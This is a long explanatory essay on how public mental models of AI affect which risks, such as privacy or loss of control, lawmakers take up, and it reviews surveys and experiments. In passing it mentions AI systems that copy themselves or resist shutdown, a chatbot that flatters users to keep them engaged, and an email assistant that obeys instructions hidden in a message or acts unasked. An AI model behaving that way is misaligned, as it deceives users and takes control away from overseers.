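# How public mental models of AI shape which risks lawmakers prioritize

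## What is a mental model of AI, and how could it affect lawmaking?

A mental model of AI is a person's working idea of what AI is and how it behaves, which they use to predict what an AI system will do. Drivers who have never looked under the hood have a similar model of their car, which serves them well enough until the car breaks down. People's models of AI vary widely. Some people picture a tool like a calculator, while others picture a collector of personal data or an agent that acts for itself. Legislatures have time to address only some of the many risks of AI, and the public's mental models may influence which ones they take up.

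In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) describe mental models as internal simulations of the outside world. People build them from experience and revise them when they learn something new. One person can hold several at a time, some as general as "AI" and some as specific as "ChatGPT", and a cue in the situation can activate one of them. Speaking of *the* public's mental model of AI is therefore a simplification. The same person may treat a chatbot as a tool at work and think of AI as a rival species after seeing a film about it.

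### One assistant, several worries

Suppose a person asks their AI assistant, which can read their email and act on it, to sort out a cancelled flight. The assistant searches the inbox for the booking, finds a passport number and card details, writes to the airline, accepts a later flight, and moves a medical appointment that clashes with the new departure.

Suppose an AI assistant reads a person's email, books them a new flight and, without being told to, moves an appointment. Someone who thinks of AI as a collector of data will notice that the company behind the assistant has now handled a passport number, card details and the name of a clinic. The company could keep or leak this information, or infer an illness from it, so this person wants limits on what the company may store and a right to have it deleted. Someone who thinks of AI as an agent will worry about what else the assistant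 might do unasked, and that it might follow an instruction a stranger has hidden in an email. This person wants the assistant to ask before it takes any step that matters, and wants an off switch that works. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool may mainly want to know who pays if the new flight is the wrong one.

None of them has misunderstood the assistant, which both reads and acts. Each mental model draws attention to a different part of what it does. A single mishap can justify both fears. If the assistant sends the clinic's letter to the owner's employer, it breaches the owner's privacy and takes an action that nobody wanted. Anyone who sorts bills into "privacy" and "control" has to decide where a rule about such an assistant belongs.

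### Privacy risk, misalignment and loss of control

Privacy risk is the risk of harm when personal information is collected, leaked, inferred or monitored. Inference is easy to overlook because it can do harm without any leak. For example, a company can infer that a customer is pregnant from shopping receipts she shared willingly.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers, its users or the public. This is close to the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by international experts. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes that definition in its account of the report.

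Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Both the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserve the term for cases with "no clear path to regaining control". By that standard, the email assistant is not a case of loss of control, because its owner can still change the password. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for such a scenario but were improving at autonomous operation. In August, the *Singapore Consensus* cited experiments on possible precursors, such as AI systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown. People use the term more loosely in everyday speech, and a voter who worries about "losing control of AI" may only be thinking of the misbehaving assistant.

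Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, but either can occur without the other. A chatbot that flatters its users to keep them talking is misaligned, but its developer can still retrain it. Conversely, the *Singapore Consensus* includes the possibility that people deliberately release a highly autonomous system. They could then be unable to recall it, even though it does what its makers intended.

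"Autonomy" causes more confusion than any of these. AI autonomy is an AI system's capacity to set goals and act without human direction. Human autonomy is people's capacity to make their own decisions, which reliance on AI may weaken. A student who asks a chatbot what to think about everything loses some human autonomy, even though the chatbot may have hardly any AI autonomy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates the two, listing loss of control under malfunctions and human autonomy under risks to society at large. Surveys and lists of risks often conflate them. "Control" is just as ambiguous. A respondent who ticks "losing control" may mean control over a machine, over life choices, or over personal data, which is really a privacy concern.

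Sentience, the capacity to sense and feel things, including pleasure and pain, is distinct from autonomy. Stories about AI usually combine the two, as Pauketat and colleagues point out, but a machine could act on its own without feeling anything.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

What people think AI is could change how serious its risks feel, because perceived risk depends partly on the qualities people see in a hazard. The best-known research on perceived risk began when the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on a range of qualities. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) explains that the ratings fell largely along two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. People dread a hazard when they feel unable to control it, when it could kill many at once, and when those who bear the risk are not those who benefit. A hazard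 is unfamiliar when it is new, its harm is invisible or slow to appear, and science does not yet understand it. Lay people's sense of risk followed dread most closely, and the more they dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it. Experts' judgments instead stayed close to expected annual deaths.

AI seen as an agent scores high on dread almost by definition, because the inability to control it is what people fear. It also scores high on unfamiliarity, while AI seen as a tool scores low on both. Data collection falls somewhere in between, because people cannot see it happening and the harm may come years later, but it seldom kills anyone and is hardly new after decades of data breaches. Slovic's account therefore suggests that a person who comes to see AI as an agent rather than a tool will find it more frightening and want stricter rules.

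This person won't necessarily put loss of control at the top of a list. Slovic's respondents rated hazards without having to choose among them, and someone can dread nuclear war far more than burglary and still spend their money on locks. Harms that have happened to people or their neighbors come to mind easily, and people tend to judge such harms more likely. Privacy could therefore outrank loss of control even among people who find loss of control more terrifying. Causation may also run the other way, since someone who already dislikes AI may be readier to believe that it has a will of its own. Experiments that describe the same AI as autonomous to some people and not to others can help determine which way it runs.

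### From a belief to a law

For a mental model to alter a statute, its influence has to pass through four links.

1. From belief to fear. A person who thinks of AI as an agent has to worry more about loss of control, or worry less about something else, than that person otherwise would.
2. From fear to policy wish. The worry has to become a demand on government. It may not: someone who fears surveillance can simply delete the app, and someone who fears uncontrolled AI may conclude that nothing can stop it, or that their own country had better build it first.
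3. From policy wish to pressure on legislators. People have to vote, write, donate or organize on the strength of the wish, or at least legislators have to believe that they will.
4. From pressure to legislative attention and law. Legislative attention is the share of speeches, hearings, reports, bills and laws that a legislature gives to a subject. Pressure has to change that share, and then change what the laws contain.

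Public pressure on lawmakers depends heavily on salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, whatever their opinion on it. Eight in ten voters may tell a pollster that they favor strict rules for AI, but if all eight choose candidates based on grocery prices, a legislator can ignore their views on AI with little risk of losing their votes.

A member of Congress can give a speech alone, whereas a federal statute normally needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature. One of the *Essays on Policy Dynamics* sets out the theory that public priorities show up more clearly where such institutional friction is low. If the public's fears do reach Congress, they should therefore be easier to see in speeches and hearings than in enacted law.

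Losses along the chain also multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four links passes on half of any change in the one before it, and that beliefs affect law in no other way. A shift in mental models would then be one sixteenth of its original size (½ × ½ × ½ × ½) by the time it reached legislation. Beliefs could therefore have a large effect on fears and almost none on legislation.

### How problems reach an agenda

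Agenda-setting is the process by which lawmakers come to consider some problems and not others. The most widely used account comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that Kingdon's framework deals with problems that people can think about in more than one way. AI is plainly such a problem.

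Kingdon described three largely independent streams in government. The problem stream consists of conditions that people want government to fix. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone asks for them. The politics stream includes elections, lobbying and the national mood. Occasionally, a crisis or a change of government opens a short "policy window", when politicians are willing to act and someone can join a problem to a proposal. Kingdon called the people who invest time and money in making that connection policy entrepreneurs.

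Mental models could enter this process at two points. They are part of the national mood, and they affect whether people see a condition as a problem in the first place. A condition becomes a problem only when people believe that something should be done about it. In Kingdon's view, as the study guide SuperSummary relates it, that belief depends partly on how people categorize the condition. Governments, for example, long treated tobacco as a crop and a source of revenue before they treated it as a cause of disease. The public has much less influence over the policy stream. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that attention often jumps to another problem before anyone can work out a solution from scratch, so proposals have to be ready in advance. This may favor privacy over loss of control, whatever voters fear, because lawyers have been drafting privacy statutes for half a century.

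Policy entrepreneurs do much of their work through issue frames, which present a subject by stressing some of its aspects, such as economic growth or ethics. Hearing a frame often enough in messages may well change the mental model a person holds. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, distinguishes three frames in American debate about AI: innovation, competition with other countries, and ethics. Because the ethics frame covers bias, human rights and safety together, evidence about the frame as a whole cannot show whether the public influenced lawmakers on privacy or on loss of control.

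A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws public and official attention to a problem. Such events can open a policy window, but many do not. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, summarizes work by the political scientist Thomas Birkland showing that the outcome depends partly on whether the public is already interested, whether the cause and harm are clear, and whether organized groups are ready to use the moment. Mental models may matter most here because they shape how people first interpret the event. When an AI system copies files out of a company's network, for example, some people will see a data breach and others will see an escape.

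Kingdon's framework helps identify where public beliefs could matter, but it is a poor way to prove that they did. DeLeo and colleagues acknowledge critics' complaints that researchers apply it loosely and disagree about what its terms mean. After the fact, almost any law will seem to have had a policy window and a policy entrepreneur.

### Rival explanations

Voters and legislators may worry about the same AI risks. Schiff calls such a match "issue congruence," a term from earlier research, and warns against reading it as strict causation. Congruence, or something like it, can arise in at least three ways without the public influencing lawmakers.

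Political leaders may shape how the public thinks about AI. Few voters have time to work out a position on AI, and many follow politicians they already trust. If a party's leaders begin to describe AI as a threat to humanity, that may lead their supporters to think of it as an agent. If so, politicians' speeches should change before public opinion does, and public opinion should split by party after the leaders split.

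A single event may also raise concern among voters and legislators without either group influencing the other. For example, both could learn of a huge leak of chatbot conversations on the same morning. Legislators also watch the same films and use the same chatbots as everyone else, so they may gradually come to share the public's mental models without having listened to the public.

The remaining rival explanation is that experts and industry shape lawmakers' priorities directly. Technology policy has traditionally been left to them. Schiff cites the political scientist William Gormley's phrase "board room politics" for complex issues that few voters follow and that officials settle among themselves, often under the influence of the firms they regulate. Signé reports Khanal and colleagues' argument that the largest technology companies have become "super policy entrepreneurs" that draw attention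 to some problems at the expense of others, present their own platforms as the solution, and pay for lobbying and research. If this explanation is right, legislators' priorities should follow testimony and lobbying even when polls show that voters have different priorities. But companies also advertise to voters, and scientists also warn them, so the public's fears and lawmakers' fears may come from the same people.

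Time-series studies, which check whose attention to AI rises first, can rule out some of these possibilities but not all, because a legislator who expects the public to become alarmed may speak up before that happens.

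## What do people imagine AI to be?

When Americans describe AI in their own words, most often they describe something useful, such as a tool, a search engine or an assistant. A smaller share describe something with a life of its own. Hardly anyone describes a machine that gathers information about them, although many bring up privacy when asked what worries them. People may therefore fear for their privacy without thinking of AI as a data collector, since they can see it as a tool and still distrust the company that owns it.

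### Twelve thousand metaphors

Most people can say what a complicated machine reminds them of, even though they often struggle to explain how they think of it. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___". Between May 2023 and August 2024, they recruited about 1,000 people a month through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, but missed four months because of technical problems. Each month's sample matched the US population on gender, ethnicity, education and age. The researchers told participants that accuracy mattered less than how they were thinking, blocked pasting, and threw out 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's. This left 11,790 metaphors.

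The researchers grouped the metaphors using software that turns each one into a list of numbers, so that metaphors with similar meanings get similar numbers. A second program gathered metaphors with similar numbers into 50 clusters, leaving out a fifth of the metaphors. The researchers then read the clusters and merged them by hand into 20 groups. For example, they combined a cluster about stringing ideas together with one about a chef combining ingredients, and named the result "synthesizer". Finally, they added each leftover metaphor to a group if it was close enough to that group's average, which left about 1,160 metaphors ungrouped.

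The most common metaphors for AI were a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%), a robot (8%) and a computer (7%). One percent of participants compared AI to a god, and 0.5% (57 people) compared it to a thief. One can sort these groups roughly by the kind of thing they describe, though they do not match the categories of tool, data collector, agent and feeling being.

| AI is like... | Groups in Cheng and colleagues | Share of metaphors |
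|---|---|---|
| an object or a store of information | tool, search engine, computer, library, mirror | 35% |
| a robot, a creature or a supernatural being | robot, genie, child, lifeform, animal, god, folklore character | 21% |
| a helpful person | assistant, teacher, friend | 13% |
| a brain | brain | 10% |
| something else | future shaper, synthesizer, unexplored realm, thief | 11% |
| (no group) | | 10% |

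Whether Americans think of AI mainly as a tool depends on whether you classify helpers such as assistants, teachers and friends as tools or agents. An assistant is like a tool because it does what you ask, but like an agent because it works out for itself how to do it. If helpers count as tools, tools lead robots and creatures by 49% to 21%. If they count as agents, the two categories are nearly equal, at 35% and 34%.

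Metaphors within the same group also differ. The robot group includes both a robot that processes information without feelings and the Terminator. In the animal group, one participant compared AI to a dog learning tricks for rewards, which is a fair description of how developers train some models. Another compared it to a tame wolf that could turn dangerous, which combines two ideas of AI. But each participant gave only one metaphor, so the study cannot show how many people hold several ideas of AI.

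None of the 20 groups of metaphors depicts AI as a data collector. The "thief" group is about the theft of drawings, writing and jobs, but not personal data. One participant predicted that companies would mostly use AI for "data security violations", but this answer was placed under "future shaper", near one about technology making people lazier. The wording of the question probably contributed, because Cheng and colleagues asked for the best metaphor for how AI *works*. That gave participants little reason to mention who owns AI or what the owners do with people's data.

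Participants occasionally mentioned feelings, often to rule them out. They described AI as a brain that operates without emotions, or a genius friend with little emotional capacity. A few did attribute feelings to AI, including one who described it as a child that is proud of its work.

### Warmer and more human

Over the period, the share of metaphors that treated AI as human-like rose by 34% from its starting level. Cheng and colleagues measured this with a language model that estimates whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it". "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because "he is a teacher" is more natural English than "it is a teacher". They also scored how close each metaphor was to words that people associate with warmth, such as friendliness and kindness, and with competence. Warmth rose by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. Comparisons to teachers, friends, assistants,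 children, robots and gods became more common, while comparisons to computers, search engines and synthesizers became less common.

Seeing AI as more human-like does not necessarily mean seeing it as more autonomous. A teacher is human-like but mostly answers questions, and the "lifeform" group, which includes things that might grow beyond human control, scored slightly lower on human-likeness than "library". *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) defines human-likeness differently, with separate categories for language that credits AI with sensing, feeling and thinking. A brain that reasons is clearly human-like under that scheme, but it ranks below a mirror on the pronoun test. The claim that Americans see AI as more human can therefore be true under one definition and false under the other, and neither definition measures whether they expect AI to act on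 its own.

The metaphors are related to people's attitudes toward AI. Together, age, gender, race and frequency of AI use explained 12% of the differences in trust. Adding the 20 metaphor groups raised this to 15%, and adding human-likeness, warmth and competence raised it to 21%. For willingness to use AI, the figures were 10%, 13% and 18%. People who called AI a thief trusted it less, and those who called it a brain or a god trusted it more. Warmth and competence predicted trust about as strongly as using AI did.

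That still leaves about four fifths of the differences unexplained, and it is unclear which way the influence runs. People may trust a chatbot because they think of it as a friend, or they may start calling it a friend because it gives them good answers. How human-like a person's metaphors are is also a poor guide to whether they trust AI. Women gave more human-like metaphors than men and trusted AI less, while non-white participants gave more than white participants and trusted it more.

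Trust also differs from fear and from a wish for regulation. Cheng and colleagues cite older experiments on crime to argue that metaphors matter for policy. People who thought of crime as a virus infecting a city were more inclined to support rehabilitation than people who thought of it as a beast preying on the city. An AI version of those experiments would have to give people a metaphor rather than ask them for one.

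### Before the chatbots

People used to associate AI with robots more readily than they do now. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reported on a survey of 1,078 people in Britain. Of those who had heard of AI, 622 answered a question about how they would describe it to a friend. Of these, 42% described computers doing something like thinking, learning or deciding, which the researchers accepted as a plausible definition. A quarter mentioned robots. Nearly 8% volunteered some anxiety, and 36 people wrote little more than a word such as "scary" or "creepy". Only 14 mentioned fiction, though far more may have got their idea of robots from it.

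The researchers then presented four hopes about AI, each with a matching fear:

- AI might help us live forever, or make us more machine than human.
- It might make daily life easier, or replace us in jobs and relationships.
- It might become the perfect friend, or make us prefer machines to people.
- It might strengthen our military, or let computers become more powerful than us.

British respondents had heard an average of roughly two and a half of these eight stories, based on the sum of their answers. Replacement (55%) and easier lives (53%) were the most familiar, and 44% had heard that computers might become more powerful than people. This last story concerned 45% and excited 7%, while 30% thought it likely to come true and 16% unlikely. Cave and colleagues call it "Uprising", but respondents never saw that label. Computers could become more powerful than people without rebelling, so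 the 30% may include people who did not expect a revolt.

The survey described AI through eight stories, which present it as a tool, a companion or a rival, but never as something that watches people. The researchers took the stories from their earlier work on how the English-speaking West imagines intelligent machines, and most are about immortality, leisure, love and war. Respondents who worried about facial recognition had no option that matched their concern.

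By 2026, chatbots had largely replaced robots in people's idea of AI. For *What do Americans think AI is?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 US adults in February which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, and 8% named robots or science fiction. The 8% is not directly comparable with the 25% for robots in the 2019 survey, because the two surveys took place in different countries and the American question asked for a technology, which invites people to name a product. Chatbots must still account for much of the change, since hardly anyone in 2019 had a chatbot to name. The share of Americans who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in 2026.

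Robots, however, became more common in the metaphor study between 2023 and 2024, while chatbots were spreading. Even people who name ChatGPT may think of it differently, one as a better search engine and another as a mind.

### Several ideas in one person

Follow-up questions can show what people mean by "AI" when they answer a poll. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* started from two 2025 American polls that seemed to contradict each other. Ipsos found people almost evenly split on whether AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, while Pew found five times as many people concerned as excited. Second Raven put the Ipsos question to 500 US adults that October, then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking of. Most had generative tools such as ChatGPT in mind, but others meant virtual assistants, search, fitness trackers, medical tools or something futuristic.

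People who considered AI's effects on society were less optimistic than those who reasoned only about their own lives. Among those who reasoned only about their own lives, 62% said the benefits outweighed the drawbacks and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who mentioned effects on society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. Second Raven concludes that what people had in mind entirely determined their verdict. That goes too far, because respondents gave their verdict first and explained it afterwards, so people who already disliked AI may have cited society's problems to justify themselves. Still, the gap is large, and it makes polls harder to interpret when they ask about "AI" without saying which AI or whose life. The most common worry about society was jobs, followed closely by privacy and surveillance. People often linked privacy to an intrusive experience of their own.

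In April 2026 YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask people, in 1,184 longer conversations, what they would tell the leaders of the biggest AI companies. The participants had opted in and do not represent the country, so the percentages matter less than how people combined their ideas. One man, who thought of AI as both a data collector and an agent, wanted to stop companies from training on his data, to have that data deleted, and to choose when an AI should "suggest vs. act". A woman praised AI in medicine, warned that it was starting to write its own code, and did not want Elon Musk or Sam Altman deciding how her government should act.

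Software sorted the conversations into 13 themes. Everyday use came up in 63% of conversations, privacy in 21% and "long term existential risk" in 20%. The existential theme includes AI weapons and shifts in power as well as AI that escapes human control, so the similar figures don't show that people worry about privacy and loss of control equally. YouGov's example for the theme is only a prediction that AI will have a bigger impact than the Industrial Revolution, nuclear power and the internet combined. Comments that humans should keep the final say over AI decisions went into a separate theme. Moving those comments into the existential theme and taking weapons out would change the figure for loss of control.

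*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), by the FrameWorks Institute, which researches how advocates should talk about social issues, describes four ways Americans think about AI and notes that everyone holds several, which sometimes compete. One is that AI is an innovation that makes life easier. Another is that it works against humanity and will take people's jobs or make them lazy. People also think of AI as a luxury that only some can afford, and as an objective instrument that does harm only in the hands of bad actors.

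Two of these habits are older than ChatGPT. *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (O'Shea, Conklin and colleagues, 2021) found Americans torn between seeing AI as a virtuous technology and seeing it as one that would eventually take over.

The habit of blaming AI's harms on misuse could matter a good deal for lawmaking. People who think this way want the misusers caught, and FrameWorks argues that they underestimate the need to regulate the industry. A voter could therefore fear what AI does and still see no reason for a law on how companies build it.

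The FrameWorks Institute also asked 250 people to define AI. Its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) groups the answers into four themes: AI imitates human intelligence, humans create it, it is computation, or it is "a sentient, autonomous entity". The last theme combines sentience with autonomy, so we can't tell from it how many people expect AI to act for itself.

These ideas seem fairly easy to shift. After participants read a one-sentence definition of AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data, 21% said their understanding had changed, and the most effective versions led people to mention sentience less. In interviews and focus groups, people who had expected AI to take over seemed reassured to hear that it was not conscious. That reassurance is mistaken, because people could lose control of an AI system even if it is not conscious. The survey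 evidence is also limited because there was no comparison group. All 250 participants read a definition of this kind and answered the same questions twice. FrameWorks Institute also had a stake in the result because it wanted to shift attention from takeover to bias. Still, if a one-sentence definition can change people's answers this much, some of the mental models that surveys record may be little more than first guesses.

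### What fixed questions add and leave out

Surveys with preset answers let researchers compare thousands of people on the same point, but they also give respondents some of the ideas. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reports on a survey of 2,519 US adults from October 2025. Before asking anything about AI, the researchers told respondents that some AI technologies work "without human supervision" and can replace humans at many tasks, which hints at an agent. Later, before the questions on generative AI, they called it "a tool".

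About 42% agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", and 33% disagreed. Only 22% agreed that such systems can make the right decisions without human supervision. Eom and colleagues interpret these answers as evidence that Americans see limited agency in AI, but the second answer doesn't support this, because a person who is terrified of runaway AI would also deny that it makes the *right* decisions unsupervised.

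Some respondents to the same survey held two views that do not fit together well. About 65% agreed that generative AI should be held responsible for the consequences of its decisions, and 42% said it only follows orders. Those figures add up to more than 100%, so at least 6% of the sample must have agreed with both statements. Some of them may have meant that the company should pay, but they had no way to say so. None of the eight statements about generative AI in that set mentioned personal data or feelings.

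A survey's definition of AI can introduce the idea of autonomy, even when the survey is about feelings. Respondents to *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, read that AI systems can perform tasks or make decisions "without explicit human instructions". This could have led people who thought of AI as a calculator to reconsider before answering. Cave and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people to describe AI themselves before giving them a definition.

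Open answers also have a weakness, because it is hard to interpret what people leave out. A person who compares AI to a Swiss Army knife may care deeply about privacy but not have thought of it in that minute. Fixed questions show what people will agree to once someone else has brought it up, so they may better predict which bills voters would support. Open answers show what comes to mind, so they are probably better for predicting what voters will raise with a legislator unprompted.

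Researchers have not settled how to compare the two, or even how to compare one set of open-ended answers with another. One discussion question at the workshop *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) was whether results can be meaningfully compared within and across studies.

### Experts and everyone else

Lawmakers hear from experts as well as voters, so it matters whether the two groups picture AI the same way. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. *AI & Society* published the research in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*. Each participant saw 15 scenarios drawn at random from 71 and rated how likely, risky, useful and desirable each one was. AI was closer to a tool in some scenarios, such as promoting innovation, and an agent in others, such as acting on moral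 principles or considering humans a threat.

The experts thought the scenarios were more likely to happen, less risky and more useful than the public did, and felt better about them overall. Risk counted half as much as benefit in the public's overall judgments, but only a third as much in the experts'. So a voter would tend to like an AI system less than a scientist would, even if they agreed exactly on how risky and useful it was. Because the researchers wrote the scenarios, the study can't show whether experts and the public would describe AI differently in their own words.

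Interviews suggest that the public and experts might not see AI very differently. Brauner and colleagues describe a study in which Jensen and colleagues interviewed 25 members of the public and 20 experts in the United States. Both groups said that AI reflects the biases of the people who make it, and both wanted human oversight where the stakes are high.

AI researchers often attribute public distrust of AI to ignorance, according to a University College London survey reported in Communications of the ACM. But Lee and colleagues, whom Brauner and colleagues cite, found that people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw greater risks in AI. If that holds generally, teaching voters how AI works will not necessarily make them less worried.

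The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Comparing general public views with expert opinions* found that the public and a non-scientific sample of technology experts both picked privacy as the area where AI's effects would be most negative by 2040. Two thirds of the public expected AI to do more harm than good to privacy. A privacy bill could therefore be a response to either group.

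## Does imagining AI as an independent agent change what people fear and want done?

People who read that an AI assistant acts for itself come to see AI as slightly more harmful. But in the most direct experiments on this question, they did not become noticeably more supportive of banning advanced AI. The researchers did not ask whether participants would rank loss of control above privacy as a concern.

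People who already dislike AI may be more likely to see it as an agent, so the researchers randomly assigned participants to read either that an AI system was autonomous or that it was not. If the two groups' fears then differed by more than chance would explain, the description caused the difference.

### An assistant called Corion

Pauketat and colleagues began with three pilot studies, with 374 Americans in total, to find out what people mean by autonomy and sentience. One group of 124 defined the words themselves. They associated autonomy with independence, freedom, decision-making and control, and sentience with feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness. Another 100 people ranked lists of capacities and treated free will as part of both concepts. A further 150 tried out the descriptions the researchers planned to use.

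In Experiment 1, 254 people recruited through Prolific read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems and looks up information. About half read seven statements describing it as autonomous, for example that it could turn itself on at any time. They also read a story in which a breeze cools the room and Corion turns itself on, drops its calculations and decides to read about wind and heat instead. The others read that Corion could never turn itself on, and that after the breeze it stayed off until someone needed a calculation. Everyone then read the same story about a bad day at work, in which Corion's boss blames it for a mistake and makes it work overtime.

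Participants rated Corion's autonomy from 0 to 100. They also used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement with three statements about harm (such as that AIs "may be harmful to future generations of people") and three in favor of bans on advanced AI.

The description greatly changed how autonomous people thought Corion was, with average ratings of 12 in one group and 75 in the other (d = 3.2). The effect size d is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of the answers, and about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Perceived harm from AI rose by only about half a point on the seven-point scale (d = 0.28). Support for bans was about a quarter of a point higher (d = 0.12), which could easily be due to chance.

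The autonomy text also raised ratings of Corion's sentience by about 30 points out of 100, although it did not mention feelings. It made people more inclined to agree that robots and AIs deserve respect and fair treatment. These effects complicate the link between autonomy and fear, because the text made people both warier of AI and more considerate toward it.

### Adding feelings

In Experiment 2, 256 new participants read a description of Corion's feelings instead of its independence. In the sentient version, Corion feels "intense pleasure" at the cool breeze and stays contented long afterwards. This version raised perceived harm about as much as autonomy had (d = 0.32) and also raised support for bans (d = 0.30). The result for bans was similar when the researchers left out the one ban statement, of three, that was about sentient AI.

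Perceived autonomy is unlikely to explain the support for bans among people who read about Corion's feelings. They also rated its autonomy about 37 points higher, but the text in Experiment 1 had raised perceived autonomy by 63 points and barely changed support for bans.

Experiments 3 and 4 described Corion as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. In Experiment 3, autonomy again increased perceived harm. Sentience no longer did, and it slightly reduced support for bans. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that news coverage may have changed people's reactions, since ChatGPT had come out in the meantime. Alternatively, seeing the labels "autonomy" and "sentience" side by side may have clashed with how people normally combine the two. Experiment 4 removed the labels and nearly doubled the sample, and the effect of sentience on support for bans disappeared.

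| Experiment | Participants | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | Effect of autonomy on support for bans | Effect of sentience on perceived harm | Effect of sentience on support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | up (0.28) | none detected | not tested | not tested |
| 2 | 256 | not tested | not tested | up (0.32) | up (0.30) |
| 3 | 741 | up (about 0.24) | none detected | none detected | down (about 0.15) |
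| 4 | 1,451 | up (about 0.11) | none detected | none detected | none detected |

The figures in parentheses are effect sizes, and those for Experiments 3 and 4 are approximate conversions from the published test statistics.

Participants perceived more harm from an autonomous assistant in all three experiments that tested this, but the effect shrank each time. The last estimate deserves the most weight because it comes from the largest sample. Later participants may also have had less to learn from a made-up assistant because more of them worked with AI (24% in Experiment 4, compared with 12% in Experiment 1).

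The researchers also pooled all four experiments in a meta-analysis. Across seven outcomes, the average effect was 0.70 for autonomy and 0.90 for sentience. These averages are a poor guide to fear or policy because the outcomes include how autonomous people thought Corion was just after reading that it was autonomous. Sentience had more influence on whether people saw a mind in Corion, but autonomy was the more reliable influence on perceived harm.

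### Why more fear did not mean more support for bans

In all four experiments, people who saw AI as more harmful also tended to support bans. The correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.58, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Yet autonomy raised perceived harm without raising support for bans.

Simple arithmetic could account for much of this. Suppose about half of any change in fear carries over to support for bans, as the correlations would suggest if fear were the cause. The effect of 0.28 on fear in Experiment 1 would then produce an effect of about 0.14 on support for bans. The experiment found 0.12, but a sample of 254 is too small to distinguish that from zero. In Experiment 4, the expected effect on support for bans would be only about 0.06, and the estimate was almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of about 0.1. So a large effect of autonomy on support for bans is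 very unlikely, but a tiny one is still possible.

The ban questions also fit the story poorly. One was about a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans", which has little to do with an assistant that turns itself on. Someone alarmed by Corion might have wanted an off switch, a license for its maker or a rule that a person must approve its decisions, but the scale covered only bans. The story also gave readers little reason to fear Corion, which used its freedom to read about the weather and whose boss treated it unfairly.

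An older experiment suggests that autonomy can affect policy views when the policy question is about the kind of machine people are shown. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed Americans a video of robots. According to Pauketat and colleagues, describing the robots as autonomous made people feel more threatened and increased their support for halting robotics research. Seeing a robot on screen may be more unsettling than reading about an assistant, and halting robotics research is an obvious response to fear of robots.

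The Corion experiments also have broader limits. The participants were Americans who take online studies and leaned liberal, and they reacted to one short text about a system that does not exist. The questions about harm covered every kind of harm, so a participant who agreed that AI may harm future generations could have been thinking of mass surveillance, unemployment or a machine takeover. Even a much larger effect would not show whether imagining an independent agent makes people care more about loss of control than about privacy.

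### Human-like wording and explicit warnings

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* did cover loss of control. 718 Americans read seven or eight pages about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or the recommendation systems that choose what people see online. Some read human-like wording, such as that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants rated several statements, including one that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI.

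Wording such as "thinks" made little or no difference to readers' concern about loss of control when the researchers combined the results for the two technologies. The result for language models alone was inconclusive. This doesn't contradict the Corion experiments, because saying that a model "thinks" suggests autonomy much less strongly than seven statements that an assistant acts independently. Readers in 2026 had probably also seen such wording many times before, and the study could not test whether years of exposure to it have an effect.

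Another 97 people read articles that warned outright of catastrophe, including one that compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. Even these articles did not clearly change their concern about loss of control. A modest change would have been hard to detect in such a small group, especially since the researchers measured that concern with different statements before and after.

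The warnings may also have changed how people thought about AI. Participants who described a conversation between a person and a chatbot used slightly more human terms for the chatbot after reading the warnings than before. The evidence is weak, because the data were only about 2.7 times as likely if the warnings had an effect as if they had none. If the finding holds up, fear can lead people to see AI as an agent, as well as the other way round.

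### Who wants regulation?

Studies that compare people instead of giving them different texts can't establish causation, but they do show which factors besides fear are associated with support for regulation.

O’Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 US adults in May 2021, before ChatGPT. They measured four general outlooks:

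- individualism, the view that people should look after themselves without interference from society
- egalitarianism, a preference for more equality between groups
- aversion to risk in everyday life
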